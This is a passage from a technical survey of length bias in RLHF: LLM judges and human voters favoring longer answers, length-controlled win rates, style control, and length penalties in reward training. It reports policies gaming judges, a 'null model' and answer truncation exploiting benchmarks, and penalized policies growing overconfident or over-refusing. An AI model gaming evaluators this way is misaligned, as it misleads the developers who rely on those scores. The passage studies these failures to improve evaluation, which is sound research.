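A higher win rate doesn't by itself show that longer answers are better, because the judges tend to prefer length too. Most of the win rates in the previous sections come from *LLM judges*, language models that decide which of two answers is better. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers. That number grows with both length and range of content, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that the judges are biased toward length.

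Changing the length of a single model's answers gives clearer evidence. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so GPT-4 Turbo scores 50% against itself. Telling the tested GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information lowered its win rate to 22.9%, while asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%.

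The underlying model was the same each time, so the difference of 41 percentage points came from the instruction. RLHF that lengthens answers can raise the score in the same way. AlpacaEval's developers at first left length uncorrected because people in their data also tended to prefer longer answers. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, however, models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that Dubois and colleagues think would probably not have worked on people.

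### Setting the length difference to zero

Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(m beats b) = σ(θ_m − θ_b + φ·tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x).

Here m is the tested model, b is the baseline, and x is the instruction. The difference θ_m − θ_b measures how much better the tested model is overall.

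The middle term accounts for length. In it, d is how much longer the tested answer is than the baseline answer, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. The coefficient φ sets how strongly length affects the result. The term uses the tanh function, which levels off at 1, because each further increase in length should matter less than the last.

The remaining term accounts for differences between instructions, since the baseline may, for example, be much better at coding than at other tasks. In this term, γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and ψ_m − ψ_b is how much that difficulty affects the comparison.

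Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of every instruction from all the models on the leaderboard together, holding ψ_m − ψ_b at one. They then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so that adding a model leaves older scores unchanged. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probability over all instructions to get the *length-controlled win rate*.

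Suppose that the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the tested answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term is 0.61, and the predicted win rate is σ(0.81), or 69%. Without the length term, it is σ(0.2), or 55%. Length accounts for three quarters of the advantage in log odds. If the answer were two standard deviations longer, the predicted win rate with the length term would rise only to 73%.

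The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. A model scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 55% into 45%.

### Scores and rankings after the correction

Dubois and colleagues gave six models the same instructions to be concise or detailed.

| Win rate when concise → when detailed | AlpacaEval | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
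| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% → 23.2% | 21.6% → 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% → 12.8% | 15.8% → 22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% → 2.9% | 4.5% → 6.8% |

The standard deviation across concise, standard and detailed answers fell from about 25% to 10% of the models' average scores. The improvement varied by model. In log odds, the scale that the regression uses, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank by 78% for GPT-4 Turbo and nearly disappeared for Mixtral. It shrank by only about 42% for the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, by a third for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and not at all for Alpaca. Either the regression misses some of the judge's preference for length, or these models' concise answers really were worse.

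The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase has a p-value of 0.07, so it could be due to chance. The closer agreement suggests that the judge favored length more than people do. It doesn't show that the corrected score measures quality alone, because Arena voters also favor longer answers.

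Models with short answers gained the most. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and rose 20 places. The 30.2% is an extrapolation to answers nearly twice as long as the model usually writes.

Dubois and colleagues report that open models trained with RLHF lost the most places, which is consistent with these models having exploited the judge's length bias. Three open models among the 15 highest-scoring dropped 8 places each, and their answers were 7% to 28% longer than the baseline's. Changes in rank mean less near the bottom, where Guanaco 13B dropped 12 places when its score fell from 3.5% to 3.0%.

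### Comparing policies at the same length

The regression works only if the length difference varies enough from one instruction to the next. If every tested answer were at least three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, tanh(d/s) would always lie between 0.995 and 1. The length term would then be nearly constant, and the regression could not separate the effect of length from the model's quality.

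When a judge compares an RLHF policy with its own SFT model, the two models' answer lengths may hardly overlap, as in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT run.

The evaluation protocol in *ODIN* avoids the problem by comparing policies that actually write answers of similar length. The best scores at each length form a method's frontier, and the better method is the one with the higher frontier. The score is

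win score = 50 + 100·(wins − losses)/n,

where n is the number of prompts. A policy that wins 50% of its comparisons, ties 20% and loses 30% gets a win score of 70, though its win rate would be 60% if ties counted as half. Differences in win score therefore look twice as large as the same differences in win rate.

A frontier requires no assumption about how length affects the judge, but it requires many training runs and is sensitive to noise. With the 300 prompts in *ODIN*, the standard error of a single win score near 50 can be as large as 5.8 points. Taking the best run at each length also favors lucky runs. For illustration, if ten equally good runs had independent errors of this size, the best would score about 9 points too high on average. A larger search gives a method more chances of a lucky run. In *ODIN*, the standard methods had the larger search, so the comparison with its own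 method is conservative.

Policies with the same average length can still differ in length on individual prompts. One policy might write 220 tokens for every prompt, while another writes 50 for simple prompts and 390 for hard ones. With equal numbers of simple and hard prompts, both average 220 tokens and would appear at the same point on the length axis.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began as a project of the research group LMSYS and later became a company, now called Arena. It estimates a strength for each model from people's votes, using the Bradley-Terry formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes an extension called style control, which adds terms for answer length and for three kinds of formatting: headers, lists and bold text. The probability that model A beats model B becomes

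σ(θ_A − θ_B + Σ_j g_j·z_j),

where z_j is the difference between the two answers in feature j, and g_j is how strongly that feature affects votes. The model strengths θ then provide a ranking corrected for style.

For length, LMSYS calculates z by dividing the difference between the two answers' lengths by their sum, then normalizing the result. Before normalization, answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 2% on this measure, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 33%, although both gaps are 20 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps alike.

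| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of the votes between otherwise equal models. The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

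Style control dropped Grok-2 mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Controlling only for length would have moved Grok-2 mini to 15th and Claude 3 Opus to 14th. Controlling only for formatting would have raised Claude 3 Opus to 8th, so a feature with a small coefficient can still change the rank of a model whose style is unusual.

Other human voters also favor longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from comparisons that users make during ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its competitor won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% (users could also choose a tie). Correcting for length alone lowered two models that often write long answers, moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st place to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

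As of 2026, Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LMArena (2025), as Arena was then called, found that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable over time in votes up to July 2025. However, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has defaulted to ratings without style control since August 2025, because style affects votes on search answers differently.

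The same regression can correct for biases unrelated to style. In May 2026, Arena added terms for two biases it had found in votes from one type of chat. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier replies. A separate ranking of AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses both votes and other signals, such as retries, file downloads and how well a model responds to corrections.

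### When length is part of quality

Like the bucket method, these regressions can't distinguish useful content from padding. For example, LMSYS notes that a step-by-step explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

Dubois and colleagues treat length as a *mediator*, a variable through which the choice of model affects the judge's preference. Their regression is meant to estimate the direct effect, which is the effect of the model with length held fixed. This is the right quantity if extra length makes the judge favor a response without improving it. If the improvement is in the extra text, the direct effect leaves out part of what a user would gain from the model.

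AlpacaEval's correction can even penalize useful length more than padding, because it estimates φ separately for each model. Suppose two models each win about 69% of comparisons with answers about one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. One adds padding that doesn't affect the judge's choices, so its φ is zero and its corrected win rate stays at 69%. The other adds useful worked examples, and its longer answers win more often as a result, which gives it a φ of 0.8 and lowers its corrected win rate to about 55%. These figures are again illustrative.

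Arena instead estimates one length coefficient for all models, so two models with the same relative length difference from their opponents get the same deduction. If voters value a model's extra text more than they usually value extra text, the surplus still counts toward its rating. This avoids the penalty in the example, but a model with useful extra text still loses credit for the average value of length.

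A corrected score is therefore not shown to be valid just because it changes little when a model is told to write shorter or longer answers. Mixtral's controlled win rate was nearly the same for concise and detailed answers, which is ideal only if the two were equally good. The human comparison described earlier suggests that GPT-4's concise and detailed answers may not be equally good.

Scale AI's correction for loading time shows how a control can remove a real advantage. Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, so the correction lowers the ratings of slower models. Scale AI suggests that users may associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, and notes that factors missing from the regression could also explain the preference. But thinking takes time, and if it improves the answer, the correction partly penalizes that improvement. Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking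 fell from 2nd place to 7th when loading time was the only control, and ranked 3rd with all the style controls together.

An experiment that changed length independently of content could settle such cases. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials. The rewriting experiments by Reber and colleagues come closer to this, but they measured reward model scores, not human votes.

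### Gaming a corrected score

Correcting for length can create new ways to game an evaluation. A developer could truncate most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the truncated answers lose and the intact ones win, a regression that adjusts for length attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length.

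When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They therefore added a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before attributing them to length. This reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2% and barely changed the scores of models whose answers hadn't been manipulated.

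They also tested two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for answers longer than the baseline's and one for shorter answers. Grouping answers by length in this way resembles the bucketing used to calculate the non-length reward gain. The length-normalized win rate divides the ordinary win rate by a function of the average length difference.

| Method | Points gained by cutting answers | Variation across length instructions | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
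|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

The length-balanced rate is by far the easiest to exploit, probably because a handful of intact answers can make up the whole "longer" group, which counts for half the score. The length-normalized rate is harder to exploit this way than the length-controlled one, but Dubois and colleagues preferred length control because it performed better on the other two measures and its result can be read as a win rate.

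Other attacks don't involve length. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every instruction. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval was 86.5%, and it also scored highly on two other automatic benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench. Controlling for length removes only the part of the judge's preference that depends on length, and this answer won for other reasons. The attack was a proof of concept, but the paper warns that an adversary could use language models to write less obvious versions.

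Ordinary training could teach a model to exploit a judge without anyone intending it. Researchers now often use the length-controlled win rate to choose between training methods. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, report as their main result that training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's rate from 22.92% to 51.66%. Taken literally, the higher score means that the small model's answers were slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo's. That may be true for AlpacaEval's relatively simple instructions, but the model could also have learned features other than length that the judge favors, and the score alone can't distinguish these explanations.

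Broader evidence suggests that judges' preferences are a poor guide to quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between these preferences and a large set of more concrete measures of alignment.

People's votes can be exploited in a similar way. In 2025, Arena extended style control to emojis and emotional tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of replies. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these added controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had customized that version of Llama to optimize for human preference, according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025). The earlier controls for length and formatting had not removed the Llama model's advantage from tone and emojis.

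## What happens when length is penalized or removed from the reward?

Length-controlled win rates correct the score but don't change the model. To keep answers from growing, developers can balance the preference data, remove the effect of length from the reward model, or penalize length during training. All of these can shorten answers, but it is harder to tell whether the answers are otherwise as good. In a 2026 experiment, a length penalty made a model's factual answers much worse.

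### Balancing the data

The simplest remedy is to drop preference pairs until length no longer predicts the winner. For each difference in length, Singhal and colleagues kept equal numbers of pairs in which the longer answer won and pairs in which it lost. They then trained new reward models and ran PPO against them. Lamparth and colleagues collect the results in a survey of such methods, and these differ widely between datasets.

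| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy | 61.5% → 52.6% | down 8.1 points | down 6.9 points |
| Correlation of length and reward | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Win rate against standard PPO | – | 57% | 44% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed almost everything the reward model had learned, and its accuracy fell nearly to chance. Singhal and colleagues report no win rate for this case, as in other cases where PPO failed to raise the reward.

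On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely changed after balancing. This can happen if labelers always choose the more thorough answer and thorough answers are usually longer. A reward for thoroughness then fits the balanced data perfectly and still rises with length.

Stack is the setting where the intervention succeeded. Answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for standard PPO and 203 for the SFT model, and they won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. Part of this lead may be because the standard policy often wrote until the token limit cut it off, and a finished answer has an advantage over a truncated one.

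Bu and colleagues repeated the method on WebGPT with a different model. Their reward model lost only about three points of accuracy, but the policy trained on it won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy and lost 45%. That policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the SFT model.

Reweighting pairs instead of dropping them can also go wrong. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 method that set the weights to improve a reward model's score on a benchmark. The reward model's accuracy on one set of harmless requests fell by 44 points. The method had reduced the weight of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the reward model learned to score short refusals higher.

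### A reward model with two heads

A reward model normally ends in a linear layer, or head, that turns the network's representation of an answer into one score. The reward model in *ODIN* has two heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). Training applies the usual ranking loss to their sum:

−log σ(r_Q(x,y_w) + r_L(x,y_w) − r_Q(x,y_l) − r_L(x,y_l)).

Preference data alone can't determine how to divide the reward between the heads, because any division with the same sum predicts the same choices. A second loss term settles this:

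|ρ(r_Q, len)| − ρ(r_L, len),

where ρ is the correlation across a training batch. Its minimum is −1, which it reaches when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head has a perfect one. A further term pushes the two heads' weights toward being orthogonal. The length head can then account for choices that depended on length, so the quality head doesn't have to. Before reinforcement learning, the developers discard the length head, and the policy optimizes r_Q alone under the usual KL penalty.

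This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length. With both PPO and ReMax, the resulting policies also scored higher at the same answer length than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the search for the ordinary policies was larger and included length penalties.

Later tests by other groups were less favorable. When Bu and colleagues applied the method to WebGPT, the resulting policy won 28% of comparisons with the ordinary PPO policy and lost 31%. Its answers were shorter, at 206 tokens against 261, so a judge that favors length would have scored it lower. In another group's test on a 3-billion-parameter model, the policy trained with the method had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, against 19.0% for the ordinary policy. That training run may have failed, since its win rate was also below the SFT model's 17.0%.

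Bu and colleagues did better by keeping the length head and making its weight depend on the prompt. The resulting policy won 37% of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28%, with answers of 228 tokens. The result comes from a single run, but it supports their view that some questions warrant longer answers.

The correlation in the loss is also computed over a batch of answers to many different prompts. A reward can be uncorrelated with length across such a batch and still favor longer or shorter answers to the same prompt. That preference can still affect length, because training shifts probability among answers to the same prompt.

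### A length term in DPO

Park and colleagues' length-regularized DPO starts from the usual objective and subtracts α for every token:

E[r(x,y) − α|y|] − β·KL(π || π_ref).

Here |y| is the length of answer y. The optimal policy has the same form as before, with r − α|y| in place of r. Solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + a term that depends only on the prompt.

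Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels the prompt term, as in ordinary DPO, and leaves the loss

−log σ(Δ + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)),

where Δ is the ordinary DPO margin. The new term has a similar role to the length head in *ODIN*. It accounts for part of the labelers' choices by length, at a fixed rate of α per token, and the policy has to learn only the rest.

The term changes how much weight each pair gets. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so Δ is zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, for example, a pair starts with a weight of 0.27 if the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter, so the policy learns more from pairs with shorter winners.

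The gains described earlier came from comparing penalized runs at a low β with unpenalized runs at a high one. That comparison is a fair test of how best to reach a given length, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. At a fixed β of 0.05, both penalty strengths that Park and colleagues tried on the Reddit summaries lowered the win rate, from about 56% to about 45% and 44%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. GPT-4, which judged the summaries, may simply have favored longer ones.

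The penalty also doesn't fully remove the dependence on length. In 11 of 12 settings, length still explained 19–37% of the variance in the implicit reward on the penalized policies' own answers, compared with 30–46% without the penalty. Some dependence is expected anyway, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens.

### Penalties during reinforcement learning

With a separate reward model, the direct approach is to subtract a length penalty from each answer's score. Singhal and colleagues based the size of this penalty on the standard deviation of the rewards, and PPO failed to learn in some of their runs with it.

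*ODIN* points out why the right charge is hard to set. Subtracting α per token removes the correlation with length only if

α = ρ·s_r/s_len,

where ρ is the correlation between reward and length, and s_r and s_len are their standard deviations. All three change as the policy changes. The experiments in the paper therefore treated α as a constant to tune. This improved scores at a given length, but by less than the two-head reward model did.

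A penalty that keeps answers short doesn't stop other exploits. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study that tested a fixed length penalty with PPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Late in training, the win rate judged by GPT-4 still fell, and the policies became overly cautious and refused too much. The study did not measure whether the policies refused more often with the penalty than without it.

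In GRPO, an additive length penalty can also reward brevity regardless of quality. If the answers in a group are about equally good, most of the difference between their rewards comes from the length term. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found that additive penalties cut length quickly and lowered the task reward at every strength tested.

Published penalties that adjust to each group's lengths can also backfire. One of them divides an answer's excess length by the standard deviation within its group. Answers to easy problems have similar lengths, so a few extra tokens bring a large penalty. This penalty cut a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark to 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for plain GRPO, while accuracy on harder competition problems stayed the same. When asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote one line of working and answered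 −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

### Multiplying instead of subtracting

The same paper proposes Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), which multiplies the reward by a factor that falls with length:

R·1/(1 + α·len/mean_len),

where mean_len is the average length in the group. A fixed charge can cancel a small reward entirely, but this factor only takes a percentage. At α = 0.33, an answer half as long as the average keeps 86% of its reward, and one 50% longer than average keeps 67%. If both have a reward of 0.9, brevity is worth 0.17 points. If both have a reward of 0.1, it is worth 0.02.

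*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* argues that the length signal is weak until answers become good, but this is only partly true because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in a group has a reward of 0.1 before the length adjustment, the division restores the length signal to full strength. The method's main protection is that a bad answer can't beat a much better one in the same group by being short.

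To set α, the researchers consider an average-length answer with the highest reward in its group. They choose the largest α at which such an answer almost never scores below the group's average. For math and code, this gave 0.33.

The chat experiments trained Qwen3 models against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a recent reward model.

| | Arena-Hard score (tokens) | Length-controlled AlpacaEval (tokens) |
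|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

The Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, which can make a large difference. GRPO raised the smaller model's Arena-Hard score by 19 points but lowered its length-controlled AlpacaEval score by 6. Extra length can't explain the larger model's improvement on Arena-Hard under GR³, because its responses hardly got longer.

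The chat runs used a weak KL penalty, with β set to 0.001 and a sigmoid limiting the reward to between 0 and 1. At the exact optimum, a reward difference of 0.01 would multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000. The math and code runs had no KL penalty.

The length factor in the chat runs was also tiny, with α = 0.00133. An answer 50% longer than average lost only 0.13% more of its reward than an answer half the average length. The factor still halved the length compared with plain GRPO, probably because of the sigmoid. The sigmoid is applied to the gap between an answer's score and a reference answer's score, and flattens out once the policy is far ahead. Going from 6 to 7 points ahead raises the reward from 0.9975 to 0.9991, about as much as shortening the answer by the average length. Length therefore matters more relative to quality as the policy improves, which fits the training curves,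 where answers first grew and then shrank.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when a penalty shortens answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the same Skywork reward model, with a KL penalty of β = 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per answer. They subtracted α from the reward for each token and tried three values of α, with four random seeds each.

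After training, the models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA. For each trivia answer, they also had to state the probability that it was correct.

| | Before training | α = 0 | α = 0.04 | α = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
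| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so at 0.5, stated confidence doesn't help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

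With the strongest penalty, the model got far fewer trivia questions right but stated slightly higher confidence. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success. Sycophancy, measured by how often the model changed its answer when challenged, showed no clear trend.

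Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, meaning that correcting one bias in the reward shifts optimization onto another. They explain it by the tendency of reward models to score confident statements higher than hedged ones. Hedging also takes words, so a length penalty lowers its reward further, and the policy drops it.

The loss of accuracy is well supported, though its size is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for TriviaQA accuracy at α = 0.08. The model became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Of the 0.19 increase in the gap between average confidence and accuracy, 0.15 came from lower accuracy and 0.04 from higher confidence. The explanation for the loss is less certain, because the researchers did not count refusals or test whether confident answers earned more reward in these runs. The penalty may have damaged the model's answers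 without causing any shift toward confidence.

The effects also depend on the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens, so there was little growth to correct. The middle setting brought length back to roughly its starting point, and the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from noise. The clear harm appeared when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length.

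The KL penalty did almost nothing to keep answers from getting shorter. In the simple stopping model described earlier, halving the length adds 0.19 nats of KL, which lowers the reward by 0.004 points at β = 0.02. Cutting 96 tokens reduces the length penalty by 3.8 points at α = 0.04 and 7.7 at α = 0.08. The reward model's higher scores for fuller answers, or the short training of 600 steps, must have kept the answers from shrinking further.

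### Why tests on fixed answers can miss the problem

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can show in general whether the correction worked. They distinguish four main outcomes according to what happens to the trained policy:

- **Success:** true quality rises, and no other irrelevant feature changes.
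- **Contaminated success:** true quality rises, but another irrelevant feature changes too.
- **Bias substitution:** true quality doesn't rise, and another irrelevant feature changes.
- **Overcorrection:** true quality falls, and no other irrelevant feature changes.

The proof constructs four cases, one for each outcome, that share a reward model, a correction and a test set and differ only in the reference policy. It uses three abstract features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The learned reward is their sum, true quality is the third feature alone, and the correction removes length from the reward. The features are uncorrelated in the test set.

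When the reference policy's features follow a normal distribution, optimizing under a KL penalty shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore also changes the average of any feature that correlates with length in the reference policy's answers.

| Correlation of length with confidence / quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
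|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 / −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 / 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Bias substitution |
| 0 / 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

(The proof works for any small positive number in place of 0.1.) All four cases have the same reward model, correction and test answers, so every score on the test set is also the same. This holds even if the tester knows the true quality of every test answer.

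Substitution here covers a change in either direction, which is broader than the name suggests. In the table, confidence falls. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5 instead, confidence would rise by the same amount and the argument would still hold.

The theorem shows that such tests can fail, not that they are useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n performance and 0.61 with PPO performance. The proof also applies only when the test answers differ from the reference policy's. If they come from the reference policy and β is known, a tester can reweight them by exp(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy will do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy moves toward answers that the reference policy rarely gives, so it works best under a strong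 KL penalty.

Many tests also don't account for the scale of the reward. Removing length usually changes the spread of the scores, and rescaling the reward is equivalent to changing β, as noted earlier. Part of a correction's effect may therefore come from a change in the strength of the KL penalty, which a test based only on rankings can't detect.

By the second theorem, measuring true quality and every irrelevant feature on the answers of both policies, one trained with the correction and one without, is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, nobody has a complete list of features or a perfect measure of quality, so a developer can show at most that nothing on a stated list got worse.

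### Re-testing published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models. The first, a calibration method, fits a curve of reward against length over all answers and subtracts it. The second, from *One Bias After Another*, finds the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it. *One Bias After Another* shares three authors with the re-test. For every prompt, Lamparth and colleagues used each reward model to select the best of 64 answers written by a small Llama model.

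On AlpacaEval prompts, calibration cut the average correlation between length and reward across all answers from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation rose slightly in magnitude, from 0.103 to 0.116.

| | Same-prompt correlation: uncorrected / activation method / calibration | Win rate against uncorrected: activation method / calibration |
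|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 / 0.005 / 0.048 | 54.4% / 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 / −0.011 / −0.099 | 46.2% / 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 / 0.087 / −0.065 | 51.5% / 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 / 0.032 / −0.138 | 51.7% / 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 / 0.041 / −0.228 | 51.8% / 51.2% |

Calibration can overshoot. Suppose recipe requests get long answers with high scores and trivia questions get short answers with low scores, while length makes no difference among answers to the same question. Reward then rises with length across all answers, and subtracting that trend penalizes the longer answers to every question. For three of the five reward models, calibration turned a slight preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones.

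Most of the length-controlled win rates are close to 50%, so neither method made a large difference to the chosen answers. The clearest loss from calibration was on grade-school math, where accuracy with the AllenAI model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Best-of-64 selection has no KL penalty, so these results may not carry over exactly to RLHF.

The researchers then surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning, including most of those described above. For five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, either in published results or in the re-test. Another twelve improved the trained policy on some measure of quality, but nobody had checked enough other features. For the remaining thirteen, the evidence didn't isolate the method's effect on the policy. None of the 30 had the evidence needed to certify success, though that doesn't mean the methods failed.

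### How strong is the evidence for GR³?

The survey doesn't cover GR³, but the same standard applies. GR³ partly meets it, because *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* compares the trained policy's answers with those from plain GRPO. Length-controlled scores improved for both model sizes, which is better evidence than a test of the reward model alone.

The chat results don't cover factual accuracy, stated confidence or sycophancy. The scores come from LLM judges, which may favor confident answers as the reward model does. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, MMLU accuracy held steady while TriviaQA accuracy fell, so a good result on one benchmark can't rule out a loss elsewhere. Both experiments used the same reward model, so the GR³ policies could also exploit any flaws it has.

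The clear harm in the other experiment came from pushing answers below their original length. GR³ kept answers at or slightly above their original length on Arena-Hard, and within 2% of it for the larger model on AlpacaEval, so it looks more like that experiment's middle setting, which caused no measurable harm. The chat results most likely reflect real improvement, but they don't rule out that some other bias also grew.

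The math results are more reliable because the reward depends on a correct final answer, which is the actual goal, and a confident tone can't earn it. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for high school students, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 52.4% of problems before training, 57.1% after plain GRPO and 60.1% after GR³. Its average response length fell from 13,213 tokens to 11,079 with GRPO and to 7,923 with GR³. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 42.4 with GRPO and 41.6 with GR³, which used about a third fewer tokens.

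## Which kinds of gaming does soft optimization let through?

A quantilizer, a soft optimizer that samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, has a simpler guarantee than the KL penalty. According to MIRI, Taylor proved that its expected cost is at most 10 times the base distribution's for q = 0.1, and at most 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound keeps rare disasters rare, but a mild fault that many ordinary answers share can still appear in every answer the quantilizer gives.

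### What the quantilizer's guarantee covers

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee and the property behind it. A quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction and scales up the rest, so no answer becomes more than 1/q times as probable as before. If D is the base distribution, Q is the quantilizer and the cost c(y) is never negative, then

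E_Q[c] = Σ_y Q(y)·c(y) ≤ (1/q)·Σ_y D(y)·c(y) = E_D[c]/q.

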